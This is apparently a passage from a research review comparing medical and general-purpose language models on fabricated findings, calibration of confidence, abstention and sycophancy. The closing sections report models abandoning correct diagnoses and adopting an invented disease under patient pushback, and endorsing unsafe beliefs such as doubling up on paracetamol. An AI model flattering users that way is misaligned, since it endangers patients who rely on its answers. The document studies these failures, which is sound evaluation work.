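The newer the underlying model, the lower the rate. Most of the questions came from medical exams, so the rates probably reflect wrong answers in general more than invented content.

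### Fabrication about medical images

Some medical models also answer questions about scans and other images, and their fabrications include describing findings that aren't in the image. In *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, Cao and Peng (November 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 image-question pairs covering CT scans, MRI scans, chest X-rays, ECGs and pathology slides.

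A quarter of the questions were ordinary ones about the image. Another quarter came with the wrong kind of image, so the model had to notice the mismatch. The other half contained false claims, either assumed or stated outright, and tested sycophancy as well as fabrication.

| Model | Type | Ordinary questions | Mismatched image | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | General | 42.8% | 48.8% | 40.3% |
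| LLaVA-Med 7B | Medical | 22.8% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | General | 55.6% | 80.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | General | 64.8% | 97.6% | 64.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | Medical | 51.2% | 52.4% | 27.0% |
| MedGemma 27B | Medical | 51.2% | 86.0% | 57.1% |

Cao and Peng compared general and medical models of equal size. On all five kinds of image, the general models LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL 4B beat their medical counterparts, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma 4B. Cao and Peng say medical fine-tuning may give "an illusion of progress", because a model may retain more medical knowledge while becoming more prone to hallucination.

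Qwen3-VL and MedGemma differ in more than medical training. MedGemma was built from Google's Gemma 3, while Qwen3-VL comes from a different developer and was trained on different data. Qwen3-VL 4B also scored 24 points higher overall than Qwen2-VL 7B, an older and larger model from the same family. Medical training can't explain that gap, since both are general-purpose models, and the gap is about two-thirds as large as Qwen3-VL 4B's lead over MedGemma 4B.

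LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-Med are more closely related, but Cao and Peng don't say which version of LLaVA-Med they used or show that it was built from LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-Med's scores are also low enough to raise doubts about the test. It did poorly even on ordinary questions and scored zero on the 250 questions that contained a false assumption. It may have accepted every false assumption, or it may have answered in a form that the scoring did not recognise.

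MedGemma's two sizes scored the same on ordinary questions, but the larger one was much better at noticing a mismatched image (86.0% against 52.4%). As with OpenBioLLM, knowing the medicine did not guarantee that a model would recognise a question it could not answer. MedGemma 27B's average rank across all combinations of image and question type did not differ significantly from those of the best general-purpose models.

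*Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) provides some further evidence against LLaVA-Med. On open-ended questions, the LLaVA-Med models hallucinated more findings than general-purpose models, but also mentioned more of the real findings. They may simply have listed more findings overall. On questions with fixed answer choices, general-purpose models also had weaknesses, particularly when asked about symptoms and measurements.

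### Medical models that fabricate less

Medical models do better on a larger image benchmark. *MedHallTune* (Yan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used a test set of 200 medical images, with 1,128 misleading questions and 1,110 ordinary ones. A misleading question might mention a tumour that isn't there, give a visible organ the wrong attribute or distort medical knowledge. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 10 on clinical accuracy, relevance, detail and safety.

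On the misleading questions, 12 open general-purpose models averaged 4.36 for clinical accuracy, and 14 medical models averaged 4.41. Several weak models lowered the medical average, including Med-Flamingo at 3.01 and MedGemma 4B at 3.75. Five medical models scored higher than every open general-purpose model.

The best medical model was only slightly ahead of the best open general-purpose model on clinical accuracy, although Yan and colleagues call the best medical models' advantage substantial. Chiron-o1, the medical model, scored 5.09, and OpenMMReasoner, the general-purpose one, scored 4.99. The lead was clearer for safety, where Chiron-o1 scored 6.46 and no open general-purpose model exceeded 5.80. Commercial general-purpose models did better than both groups on clinical accuracy, with GPT-5 at 5.75 and OpenAI's o3 at 5.77.

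So far, LLaVA-Med's results have depended heavily on the benchmark. It came last in Cao and Peng's test, but in Yan and colleagues' test it scored 5.03 and was one of the five medical models ahead of all the open general-purpose ones. Yan and colleagues accepted free-text answers and gave partial credit, which may have helped it. But *Sparse Spectral LoRA* also used free-text answers and found that LLaVA-Med models fabricated more than general-purpose ones, so the answer format can't be the whole explanation. The tests may also have used different versions of the model, since Yan and colleagues tested version 1.5.

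The stronger evidence in *MedHallTune* comes from a second experiment, in which Yan and colleagues fine-tuned each of four general-purpose models and LLaVA-Med on questions and answers about medical images. About half of the questions were misleading, and their answers corrected the false content. For example, when asked whether the image showed a ruptured heart wall, the model was trained to answer that there was no visible evidence of one. The researchers then compared each fine-tuned model with the same model before this training, so these are matched pairs.

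| Model | Misleading questions: before | Misleading questions: after | Ordinary questions: before | Ordinary questions: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 4.21 | 4.68 | 5.95 | 6.56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4.28 | 5.29 | 6.12 | 6.17 |
| InternVL 1.5 4B | 4.25 | 5.01 | 6.02 | 6.61 |
| InternVL 2.5 8B | 4.82 | 4.97 | 6.03 | 6.49 |
| LLaVA-Med 1.5 7B | 5.03 | 5.92 | 6.28 | 6.67 |

All five models improved on misleading questions. They also improved on ordinary questions, so they had not just learned to reject whatever the user asked. LLaVA-Med's largest gain was on questions about things absent from the image, which are the closest to fabrication as defined here. Its score on those questions rose from 4.69 to 6.25.

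GPT-4o wrote the training answers and graded the results, so the models might have scored higher partly by learning its style. When Yan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 do the grading, LLaVA-Med's score still rose from 4.91 to 5.86. Training it on 10,000 examples written by Gemini 2.5 Pro worked slightly better than training it on the same number from GPT-4o. Two people with medical training also scored 600 answers, and their rankings correlated well with GPT-4o's, averaging between 0.78 and 0.86 depending on the measure.

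These checks make it unlikely that only the style of the answers improved. But the test questions were made the same way as the training questions, and a clinician's mistakes may be different. On other sets of medical image questions, most scores rose, but InternVL 2.5 lost about 7 points on two of them, so training against fabrication can damage a model's other abilities.

MedGemma has also done better than its base model, Gemma 3. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) compared the two at matched sizes on difficult real cases. At 4 billion parameters, MedGemma had a lower rate of completely wrong diagnoses in all eight specialties, and its accuracy score in nephrology was 0.241 higher. At 27 billion parameters, it did better in some specialties but had no advantage in nephrology, neurology or radiology. These results don't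 measure fabrication directly, since a model can also reach a wrong diagnosis by reasoning badly from real findings. But if medical training had made MedGemma 4B much more likely to invent findings, its diagnoses would probably have got worse.

### The comparisons side by side

The table below separates matched pairs from the rest. Higher percentages and ten-point scores are better, except in rows that give a hallucination rate.

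| Source | Medical model and comparison | Matched? | Task | Better result | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorfner and colleagues | OpenBioLLM-70B and Llama 3 70B Instruct | Probably | Noticing missing information | General | 62.9% against 91.7% |
| Dorfner and colleagues | JSL-MedMNX and Mistral 7B Instruct | Probably | Noticing missing information | Medical | Medical model scored 52.25%, above its base |
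| Yan and colleagues | Five models after and before training against fabrication | Yes | Misleading questions about images | After training | 0.15 to 1.01 points out of 10 |
| *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* | MedGemma and Gemma 3 | Yes | Diagnosis, an indirect measure | Medical at 4B, mixed at 27B | At 4B, fewer completely wrong diagnoses in all eight specialties |
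| Cao and Peng | LLaVA-Med 7B and LLaVA-1.5 7B | Approximately | Image questions, mostly misleading | General | 7.5% against 40.3% |
| Cao and Peng | MedGemma 4B and Qwen3-VL 4B | No | Image questions, mostly misleading | General | 27.0% against 64.2% |
| Kim and colleagues | Four medical and seven general models | No | Seven hallucination tests | General | Medians of 51.3% and 76.6% |
| *Readable but Not Controllable* | Three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | No | Mostly exam questions | General | Hallucination rates of 44.6% to 57.3% against 20.8% |
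| Yan and colleagues | 14 medical and 12 open general models | No | Misleading questions about images | About equal | Averages of 4.41 and 4.36 out of 10 |

The unmatched comparisons mostly favour general-purpose models, while the matched ones are mixed. One would expect this if the large gaps in the unmatched comparisons arose mainly because the general-purpose models were newer and larger, and if the effect of medical training depended on how developers did it. There are too few matched results to estimate an average effect, but they show that medical fine-tuning can reduce fabrication. The OpenBioLLM result makes it likely that some medical fine-tuning increases fabrication considerably.

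### Medical models released in 2026

Researchers have compared newer medical models with their base models, but mostly on accuracy. *Medmarks* (2026) tested six recent medical models, including MedGemma 1.5 and Baichuan-M3, and found that medical versions generally beat their general-purpose counterparts across a large set of medical benchmarks. Some pairs differed in more than medical training. Baichuan-M2 beat Qwen 2.5 32B, but it had also been trained in step-by-step reasoning, which the Qwen model had not.

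No published study appears to have compared fabrication in a medical model released in 2026 with fabrication in its base model. Google announced MedGemma 2 only on 3 December 2026, so independent researchers have had almost no time to compare it with Gemma 4. MedGemma 2's higher MedQA score cannot substitute for that comparison, since OpenBioLLM-70B did about as well as Llama on medical questions but was far worse at noticing missing information.

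*Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (November 2026) reports that MedGemma, GPT-5-mini and Qwen 3 had the lowest hallucination rates when they rewrote radiology reports for patients. The result is hard to use because MedGemma was also the judge, so it graded its own summaries as well as those of the other models. In addition, neither GPT-5-mini nor Qwen 3 is MedGemma's base model.

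The accuracy studies give some idea of when medical training helps. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) compared Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B with the same prompts and settings. MedGemma answered 53.3% of MedQA questions correctly, 6.8 percentage points more than Gemma. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), medical adaptation improved answers from 7-billion-parameter models, but the same technique made a 24-billion-parameter model worse. The larger model may have had less to gain because it started with more medical knowledge.

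*MMBU* (2026), a benchmark of medical image understanding, shows that the effect also varies with the medical field and the pair of models compared. MedGemma improved on its general-purpose counterpart in several fields, while Lingshu-32B did worse than its counterpart in most of them. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) found no consistent advantage for medical models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and concluded that data quality and training method mattered more than whether a model had been adapted for medicine.

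### What this means for commercial systems

Results from small open models are weak evidence about the size of any effect in a current commercial system, because the best commercial general-purpose models are much more capable than the base models in these pairs. A more capable model may already encode most of the medicine in a training set, so fine-tuning would add fewer unfamiliar facts. But if its developer has put a lot of effort into training it to abstain, fine-tuning could also cause a larger loss of that behavior.

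General-purpose models are also improving fast enough to overtake medical ones. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that medical training raised MedGemma 4B's reasoning score by about 17% over its base model's, but Qwen3-8B, which had no medical fine-tuning, had the highest average of all the models tested. A vendor that keeps an old medical model because of its specialist training could see more errors than one that switches to a newer general-purpose model.

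Comparisons that give the model the source text are the most relevant to scribes and summarisers. *MedMeta* (2026) asked models to write the conclusions of medical meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies. LLM judges rated MedGemma's conclusions above Gemma's when both models wrote from memory. When both received the underlying studies, neither the LLM judges nor human experts found a significant difference.

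Pandit and colleagues found something similar when models had to detect fabricated answers. Without reference material, the Llama 3.1 version of UltraMedical had an F1 score of 0.619 for catching fabrications without raising false alarms, compared with 0.522 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. With reference material, UltraMedical scored 0.773 and Llama 0.797. UltraMedical's extra medical knowledge probably helped less once it was given the relevant facts, though the two models are only approximately matched.

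A scribe always has the transcript, so extra medical knowledge may do little to reduce its fabrications. Medical training could still do harm, because a consultation often leaves out something the note template asks for. *MedMeta* gave models studies containing the evidence they needed, but OpenBioLLM did worst on the part of LongHealth where the answer was missing. A vendor that tests a fine-tuned scribe only on complete consultations could miss the same failure.

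## Does medical training change how models express uncertainty?

If a model expresses doubt when it is likely to be wrong, a clinician knows which answers to check. Medical training can change how a model expresses doubt, but not in a consistent direction. Some medical models are more overconfident than the general-purpose models they came from or resemble, and at least one was less overconfident on an exam. The results also depend on which sign of confidence the researchers measured.

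### Wording, stated confidence and computed probability

Readers see a model's confidence mostly through its wording. "This may be a contusion" expresses more doubt than "this is a contusion." Researchers have people or a program rate how certain each answer sounds, then check whether the firmer answers are right more often. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports such a test of general-purpose models. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when its wording was firm, but Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate regardless of wording. Models also express caution through disclaimers such as "I am not a doctor." These don't tell the reader which claim is doubtful, and they have become rarer across model versions.

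Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as 90%. They can do this even with commercial models that return only text. But the model generates the number the same way as the rest of its answer, so it may just produce a figure that often follows such a request.

The third option is to read the probabilities the model computes. On a multiple-choice question, these are the probabilities that each option's letter or number is the next token. Suppose a model gives 0.54 to A, 0.18 to B, 0.12 to C and 0.06 to D, with the rest on other tokens. Dividing each by their total of 0.90 gives A a confidence of 60%.

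Free-text answers have no list of options, so researchers often average the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. An average of −0.10 corresponds to a typical probability of about 90% per token. The average partly measures how predictable the wording was, since a model can give the same diagnosis almost every time but phrase it in several ways. Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

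Researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to test whether a model's confidence helps identify its errors. If every right answer is paired with every wrong one, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. For example, if two right answers have confidences of 90% and 70%, and two wrong ones have 80% and 60%, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than a coin toss at telling right answers from wrong ones.

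### Are fine-tuned models less sure but more assertive?

The largest set of matched pairs comes from science in general, not medicine. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) introduced SciFactCheck, a benchmark of 2,500 prompts covering 500 concepts in each of five fields. Most of the concepts came from highly cited survey papers. Each of 18 models wrote a 200-word paragraph about every concept from memory, then listed references to support it. Seven were scientific models that could be compared with the general-purpose models they came from. None was a clinical model, although half of the life-science concepts were medical.

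A program rated how certain each sentence sounded from 1 to 6, and the team used the average log probability to measure internal confidence. They concluded that scientific fine-tuning made models less confident internally but more assertive in their wording. The median wording score was 4.869 for the scientific models and 4.837 for the general-purpose ones, and the median log probabilities were −0.154 and −0.125, respectively.

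This would be a worrying combination in a medical model, because the text would sound surer as the model became less sure. But the wording scores differ by only 0.032 on a six-point scale, which a reader would be unlikely to notice. The general-purpose group also included two Llama 2 chat models that did not belong to any of the seven pairs. Both had high internal confidence and relatively unassertive wording, so they made both gaps larger. The pairs themselves give a less consistent picture:

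| General-purpose model → scientific model | Median wording certainty | Median log probability | Less sure but more assertive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B → S1-Base-8B | 4.892 → 4.940 | −0.095 → −0.141 | Yes |
| Tulu 2 7B → SciTulu 7B | 4.812 → 4.854 | −0.162 → −0.226 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B → SciLitLLM1.5-7B | 4.845 → 4.806 | −0.114 → −0.168 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenScholar-8B | 4.821 → 4.820 | −0.358 → −0.370 | No |
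| Qwen2.5-14B → SciLitLLM1.5-14B | 4.860 → 4.845 | −0.112 → −0.097 | No |
| Qwen3-32B → S1-Base-32B | 4.877 → 4.898 | −0.147 → −0.107 | No |
| Tulu 2 70B → SciTulu 70B | 4.826 → 4.839 | −0.202 → −0.166 | No |

Only two of the seven pairs fit the headline result. Internal confidence fell in all four smaller scientific models and rose in all three larger ones, so the result may not apply to larger models. The models' wording barely changed in any pair. Every model was told to write only factual claims, which probably discouraged hedging.

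Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the models learned the assertive style of scientific papers without gaining the knowledge behind it. This could explain the results for S1-Base and SciTulu, but SciLitLLM was also trained on scientific journals and textbooks, and its wording became slightly less assertive.

In five of the seven pairs, the scientific model also abstained from giving references more often. Abstentions stayed the same in one pair and fell from 1,223 to 91 in the other. S1-Base-32B, for example, gave no references for 304 of the 2,500 prompts, compared with 3 for Qwen3-32B, though nearly every model wrote nearly every paragraph. Some of these abstentions may be formatting failures, because the counts include responses in which the software found no references. Even so, the counts are not evidence that scientific training generally makes models less willing to abstain.

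The evidence that scientific training made the models less accurate is somewhat stronger. All seven scientific models did worse than their partners at citing publications that exist. Five also did worse when software checked their claims against the survey papers, but those checks barely agreed with human judgements.

### Overconfidence about medical jargon

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) directly compares a medical model, UltraMedical, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, although the two are only approximately matched. Keng and Sun gave both models sentences from patient records. In one task, the models had to choose the correct definition of a medical term from five options. In the other, they had to judge whether a word was jargon that a layperson was unlikely to understand. Half of the 2,990 test words were jargon, so guessing would score about 50% on this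 task.

Llama chose the right definition 76.1% of the time and UltraMedical 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Llama scored 58.8% on identifying jargon, and UltraMedical scored 53.1%. UltraMedical was also more overconfident on both tasks. When the two models had similarly high confidence, UltraMedical's answers were right less often.

UltraMedical and Llama disagreed on 565 words. On 563 of them, UltraMedical answered "jargon" and Llama answered "not jargon". UltraMedical was wrong on 367 of those 563 words, and Llama was wrong on the other 196. UltraMedical seems to have had a lower threshold for calling a word jargon, which would also explain why it did almost as well as Llama on definitions.

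In these disagreements, UltraMedical was also more confident than Llama when it was wrong. A model gives each option a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores to probabilities. The gap between the two options' logits averaged 3.04 when UltraMedical was wrong and 1.64 when Llama was wrong. These gaps correspond to confidences of about 95% and 84%.

Keng and Sun then looked for the cause inside the models. A language model contains attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the text, and blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process it further. The researchers split the model's final scores into the direct contribution of each component:

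final scores = Σⱼ wⱼ × (contribution of component j)

The same components tended to matter in the original and fine-tuned models, and the same four were the most accurate on definitions. Fine-tuning had apparently strengthened some components that favoured the answer "jargon", rather than moving the knowledge of jargon elsewhere in the model.

Adjusting the weights using 1,200 training examples, with the rest of the model unchanged, raised UltraMedical's accuracy on identifying jargon from 53.1% to 56.1% and lowered Llama's from 58.8% to 57.8%. In UltraMedical, the adjustment almost switched off one attention head and one MLP block. UltraMedical recovered about half of the original gap between the two models, which is good evidence that a bias towards one answer caused much of it.

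The method measures only each component's direct effect on the answer, so it could miss changes that act through later layers. The researchers also tried to train a more closely matched medical model, but the results were not reliable enough to use.

### What MedGemma and medical image models show

Three 2026 studies compared the confidence of MedGemma 27B and Gemma 3 27B and got different results. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika et al., 2026) tested both models on 1,552 questions from the exam that Spanish doctors take to enter specialist training, and measured confidence by the probabilities the models gave the answer options. MedGemma was less overconfident than Gemma but also less accurate. Their scores imply that MedGemma answered about 74% of the questions correctly and Gemma about 76%. MedGemma's confidence was no better than Gemma's at separating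 right answers from wrong ones.

MedGemma's lower confidence was therefore closer to its real accuracy, but no more useful for deciding which answers to check. Across the four models in the study, 13% to 38% of correct answers came with a clinically unsound reason for rejecting another option, and the models were about as confident in these answers as in those with sound reasons.

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) found that MedGemma and Gemma had similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions about Finnish patient records, but MedGemma had much poorer calibration. The gap between confidence and accuracy in its worst confidence bin was 0.707, compared with 0.277 for Gemma. One bin can contain very few answers, so these figures may exaggerate the difference in ordinary use.

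The third study, *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues, 2026), asked the models to classify more than 17,000 small images of bowel tissue and state their confidence from 0 to 100. MedGemma gave the same confidence for 96% of the images. Its AUROC was 0.499 on one set of images and 0.528 on the other, so its stated confidence was almost useless for finding errors. Gemma used nine different values and had an AUROC of about 0.70.

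MedGemma's problem depended on the prompt. The team had chosen the prompt that gave the best classifications, without checking its effect on confidence. With a differently structured prompt, MedGemma's stated confidence became about as useful as Gemma's for choosing which images to send to a specialist. A hospital could therefore make a confidence score much less useful by changing only the prompt. Because the prompt mattered and the service that ran the models didn't identify their exact versions, the study can't show that medical training alone caused the original difference.

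Comparisons of other medical image models are also mixed. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, asked four models 1,179 questions with fixed answer choices:

| Model | Type | Calibration error of stated confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | Medical | 44.3% | 0.495 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | General | 32.7% | 0.564 |
| Molmo | General | 27.7% | 0.519 |
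| MedVLM-R1 | Medical | 25.6% | 0.496 |

Based on LLaVA-Med's result, Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning on medical data may damage calibration. But MedVLM-R1, another medical model, had the lowest error, and it was trained with reinforcement learning. These comparisons don't pair medical models with their own base models, so the differences could also come from the base models. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025), an older text-only study, likewise found that calibration varied between medical models. Meditron 7B was overconfident at moderate confidence levels, while MeLLaMA 13B was fairly well calibrated.

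General-purpose models are overconfident on medical images too. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, and all were more confident than accurate. Qwen3-VL 32B averaged 95% confidence but answered 65% of questions correctly. Larger models were not consistently better calibrated, and no style of prompt fixed the problem.

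Some of this overconfidence probably comes from the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were much worse calibrated after instruction tuning than before it. Most medical models are compared with chat models, which may already be overconfident, so a medical model that is no worse than the chat model can still be badly calibrated.

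### Repairing calibration

The simplest repair is to rescale a model's confidence after it has answered. Temperature scaling divides every logit z by a number T before the model converts them to probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Researchers choose T using a set of questions with known answers. If T is 2, the 3.04 gap in UltraMedical's errors shrinks to 1.52, and confidence falls from about 95% to 82%. Platt scaling works similarly, but fits a curve that converts the old confidence into a new one, so it can also correct a confidence level that the model states as a number.

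Rescaling a model's stated confidence can remove most of its average calibration error. Byun and colleagues applied Platt scaling to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and calibration error fell from 0.243 to 0.038 on questions with fixed choices and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended ones.

But these methods keep the answers in the same order of confidence. A wrong answer that scored higher than a right one before still does afterwards, so AUROC doesn't improve. The team raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 percentage points by adding a second signal, which estimated whether each answer was based on the image.

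A developer can also train the model to state confidence that better matches its accuracy. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) had MedGemma 4B answer each training question ten times. If six answers were right, the target confidence was 60%, and training penalised the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and that target. They also trained the model to change its confidence when they removed the image or altered the answer options.

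After further training, MedGemma's average calibration error across three sets of medical image questions fell from 0.416 to 0.155, and its AUROC rose from 0.549 to 0.693, with no overall drop in accuracy. This is good evidence that further training can improve a medical model's calibration as well as damage it.

The gains were uneven. On the easiest set, AUROC improved from 0.628 to 0.926, but calibration error rose from 0.146 to 0.184. On the hardest set, where the model answered only about 23% of questions correctly, calibration error fell from 0.656 to 0.184, but AUROC was still only 0.514. The model had learned to state low confidence on hard questions, but its stated confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

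Changing how the model gives its answer may also improve calibration. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) trained two versions of the same medical model. One generated its answer as text, and the other assigned a probability to each possible answer directly. The second version was much better calibrated on most tasks and about as accurate, but worse at counting cells. It also received more detailed training signals, so the new output format may not account for all of the improvement. Each type of task had only 126 to 200 test cases.

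*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning could considerably change the quality of a model's confidence scores, even between one pass through the training data and the next. A vendor that adjusts a model's confidence scores may therefore have to do so again after further training.

### What it costs to defer uncertain answers

Once a model's confidence is reasonably reliable, a system can answer only when confidence is high and pass other questions to a clinician. The share of questions it answers is its coverage. *MedBayes-Lite* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on small medical models that choose among fixed answers rather than write text. The system runs the model 15 times with random parts switched off, averages the probabilities, rescales them and defers any answer below a confidence threshold.

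With a threshold of 0.7, the system deferred 97% to 99% of wrong answers on MedMCQA, compared with about 55% for the original models. But for one of the models, PubMedBERT, coverage fell from 54% to 10%:

| Method | Calibration error | Coverage | Accuracy when it answered | Right answers per 1,000 questions | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.255 | 54.1% | 57.1% | 309 | 232 |
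| Temperature scaling only | 0.081 | 21.7% | 72.1% | 156 | 61 |
| MedBayes-Lite | 0.023 | 10.0% | 81.8% | 82 | 18 |

Out of 1,000 questions, MedBayes-Lite would give a clinician 214 fewer wrong answers and 227 fewer right answers than the original model. Deferring 90% of questions at random would also defer about 90% of the wrong answers, so the 97% figure is less impressive than it sounds.

MedBayes-Lite was no better than the original model at ranking its answers from most to least reliable. A hospital could probably get a similar result by setting a much higher threshold for the original model. The advantage of calibration is that answers right at an 80% confidence threshold would be correct about 80% of the time.

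Coverage was even lower for PubMedBERT with MedBayes-Lite on MedQA, where it answered 2.6% of questions and got 53.9% of those right. MedBayes-Lite made little difference for models that were already well calibrated.

The system also missed some medically important errors. Its confidence hardly changed when the researchers corrupted numbers or vital signs in the questions, so it would be unlikely to defer a question because of an implausible dose.

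Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree can help identify errors, but not reliably. In the bowel-tissue study, Sinhal and colleagues found that agreement across five versions of the prompt was a better guide to MedGemma's errors than its original stated confidence. But in the MedBayes-Lite study, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5 7B often repeated the same wrong answer. On one set of questions about medical research, its calibration error was higher when based on agreement (0.445) than on stated confidence (0.167).

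### Confidence on an exam and abstention in use

Most of these results concern confidence on questions that the model had to answer. In the Spanish exam, the bowel-tissue test and the MedBayes-Lite experiments, the researchers calculated what would happen if someone withheld the least confident answers, but the models themselves did not abstain.

On the Spanish exam, a wrong answer loses a third of a mark, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 25%. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found that abstaining never improved the models' scores, because even the least confident answers were right more often than that. The harm from a wrong drug dose is far greater than a third of the benefit of a right one, so a clinical system would need a much higher confidence threshold for answering.

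Other tests measure whether the model itself abstains. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) used four versions of medical exam questions, with or without key facts and with or without an option to abstain. Adding the option increased the models' uncertainty far more than removing the facts did. Larger models and more elaborate prompts made little difference. Although this was a multiple-choice test, it suggests that a note template should include an explicit choice such as "not discussed" rather than rely on the model to leave a field blank.

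LongHealth's missing-information task, on which OpenBioLLM-70B did much worse than Llama, is closer to clinical use. *MedLoCoMo* (2026) tests something similar with long medical dialogues that span several hospital admissions. MedGemma 27B was good at abstaining when a question had no answer, but weak at answering questions that required information from more than one admission. Lingshu-32B answered those questions better than the other medical models but failed to abstain when it should have. A medical model can therefore get a good overall score by abstaining well, even if it is poor at finding facts.

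These abstention tests are more relevant to scribes and summarisers than exam confidence is, but they still use prepared questions. A scribe rarely receives a question and must detect unprompted that, for example, nobody mentioned the patient's allergies. None of these studies measured how often scribes do this in routine use.

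## Do medical models give way more easily to what a user says?

Medical training could also affect sycophancy, the other half of deference, but studies disagree on whether it makes models more or less sycophantic. In two text-only tests from 2026, MedGemma gave way much less often than its base model, Gemma 3. Results from two studies of medical image models were far less favourable, and one study concluded that medical fine-tuning makes sycophancy worse.

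Much of this conflict disappears when each medical model is compared with its own base model or a closely related one. But the good results in text all come from one model family, MedGemma, and involve pressure from patients, not clinicians.

### Patients who suggest the wrong diagnosis

The best-controlled test is *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, October 2026), which tested nine models on 1,391 cases written as if patients were describing their own symptoms. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses. A second language model, playing the patient, then argued for a particular diagnosis over three turns without adding any symptoms or test results. Because the evidence never changed, the researchers counted any move towards the patient's belief as sycophancy.

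The patient's belief could be the correct diagnosis, a close but wrong alternative, an unrelated disease, a problem with an unrelated organ, or an invented disease such as "Avernex syndrome". The patients also argued in different ways. One had spent the night reading health forums, one could not face the model's diagnosis, one had asked other chatbots, and one claimed to have a rare disease that doctors kept missing. Two control patients named no diagnosis. One asked only practical questions, and the other kept expressing doubt.

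| Outcome after three turns | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its leading diagnosis when the patient argued for a close but wrong one | 79.2% | 48.3% |
| Adopted an invented disease | 50.0% | 26.2% |
| Changed its leading diagnosis when the patient only expressed doubt | 91.5% | 40.5% |
| Changed its leading diagnosis when the patient only asked practical questions | 6.2% | 4.7% |
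| Kept a correct diagnosis when the patient argued for a close but wrong one (MedQA cases) | 17.7% | 60.3% |

On the MedQA cases, three turns of argument for a close but wrong diagnosis reduced Gemma's accuracy from 40.2% to 8.1% and MedGemma's from 46.4% to 29.4%. Both models were stable when nobody challenged them, so the large differences come from how they responded to pushback.

This is strong evidence that MedGemma 27B gives way to patients less easily than Gemma 3 27B does. The evidence that medical knowledge is the reason is weaker, because MedGemma's training also included distillation and reinforcement learning, which could have had the same effect.

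MedGemma was also only average among the nine models. Four general-purpose models changed their leading diagnosis less often under the same pressure, including Claude Sonnet 5 (29.5%) and Qwen3.5-9B (39.9%), which has a third as many parameters as MedGemma. Gemma 3 was one of the two models that gave way most, so MedGemma, its medical version, had a lot of room to improve.

The simulated patients described their cases in clinical language that few real patients would use, and the researchers turned off the models' optional reasoning modes. Both limits apply equally to Gemma and MedGemma, so they are unlikely to explain the gap between them.

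### Safer answers or vaguer ones?

In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) tested whether models go along with unsafe health beliefs. They wrote 600 five-turn conversations in which a user wants, for example, to combine two medicines that both contain paracetamol, or to leave a charred-looking burn alone because it doesn't hurt much. The user first asks about the idea, then cites personal experience, then friends and family, then online articles, and finally demands agreement. Across 20 models, the share of answers supporting the unsafe belief rose from 5.9% on the first turn to 75.7% on the last.

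An LLM judge labelled each answer safe, unsafe or ambiguous. An ambiguous answer doesn't support the belief but doesn't clearly reject it either. The sample included MedGemma and Gemma 3 at two sizes:

| Model | Unsafe | Ambiguous | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.9% | 15.7% | 16.4% |
| MedGemma 4B | 46.2% | 33.6% | 20.2% |
| *Change, in points* | −21.7 | +17.9 | +3.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.4% | 14.1% | 24.4% |
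| MedGemma 27B | 47.6% | 20.1% | 32.2% |
| *Change, in points* | −13.8 | +6.0 | +7.8 |

Medical training reduced unsafe answers more in the small model than in the larger one. But in the small model, ambiguous answers replaced more than four-fifths of the unsafe answers that were eliminated. In the larger model, safe answers replaced more than half of them.

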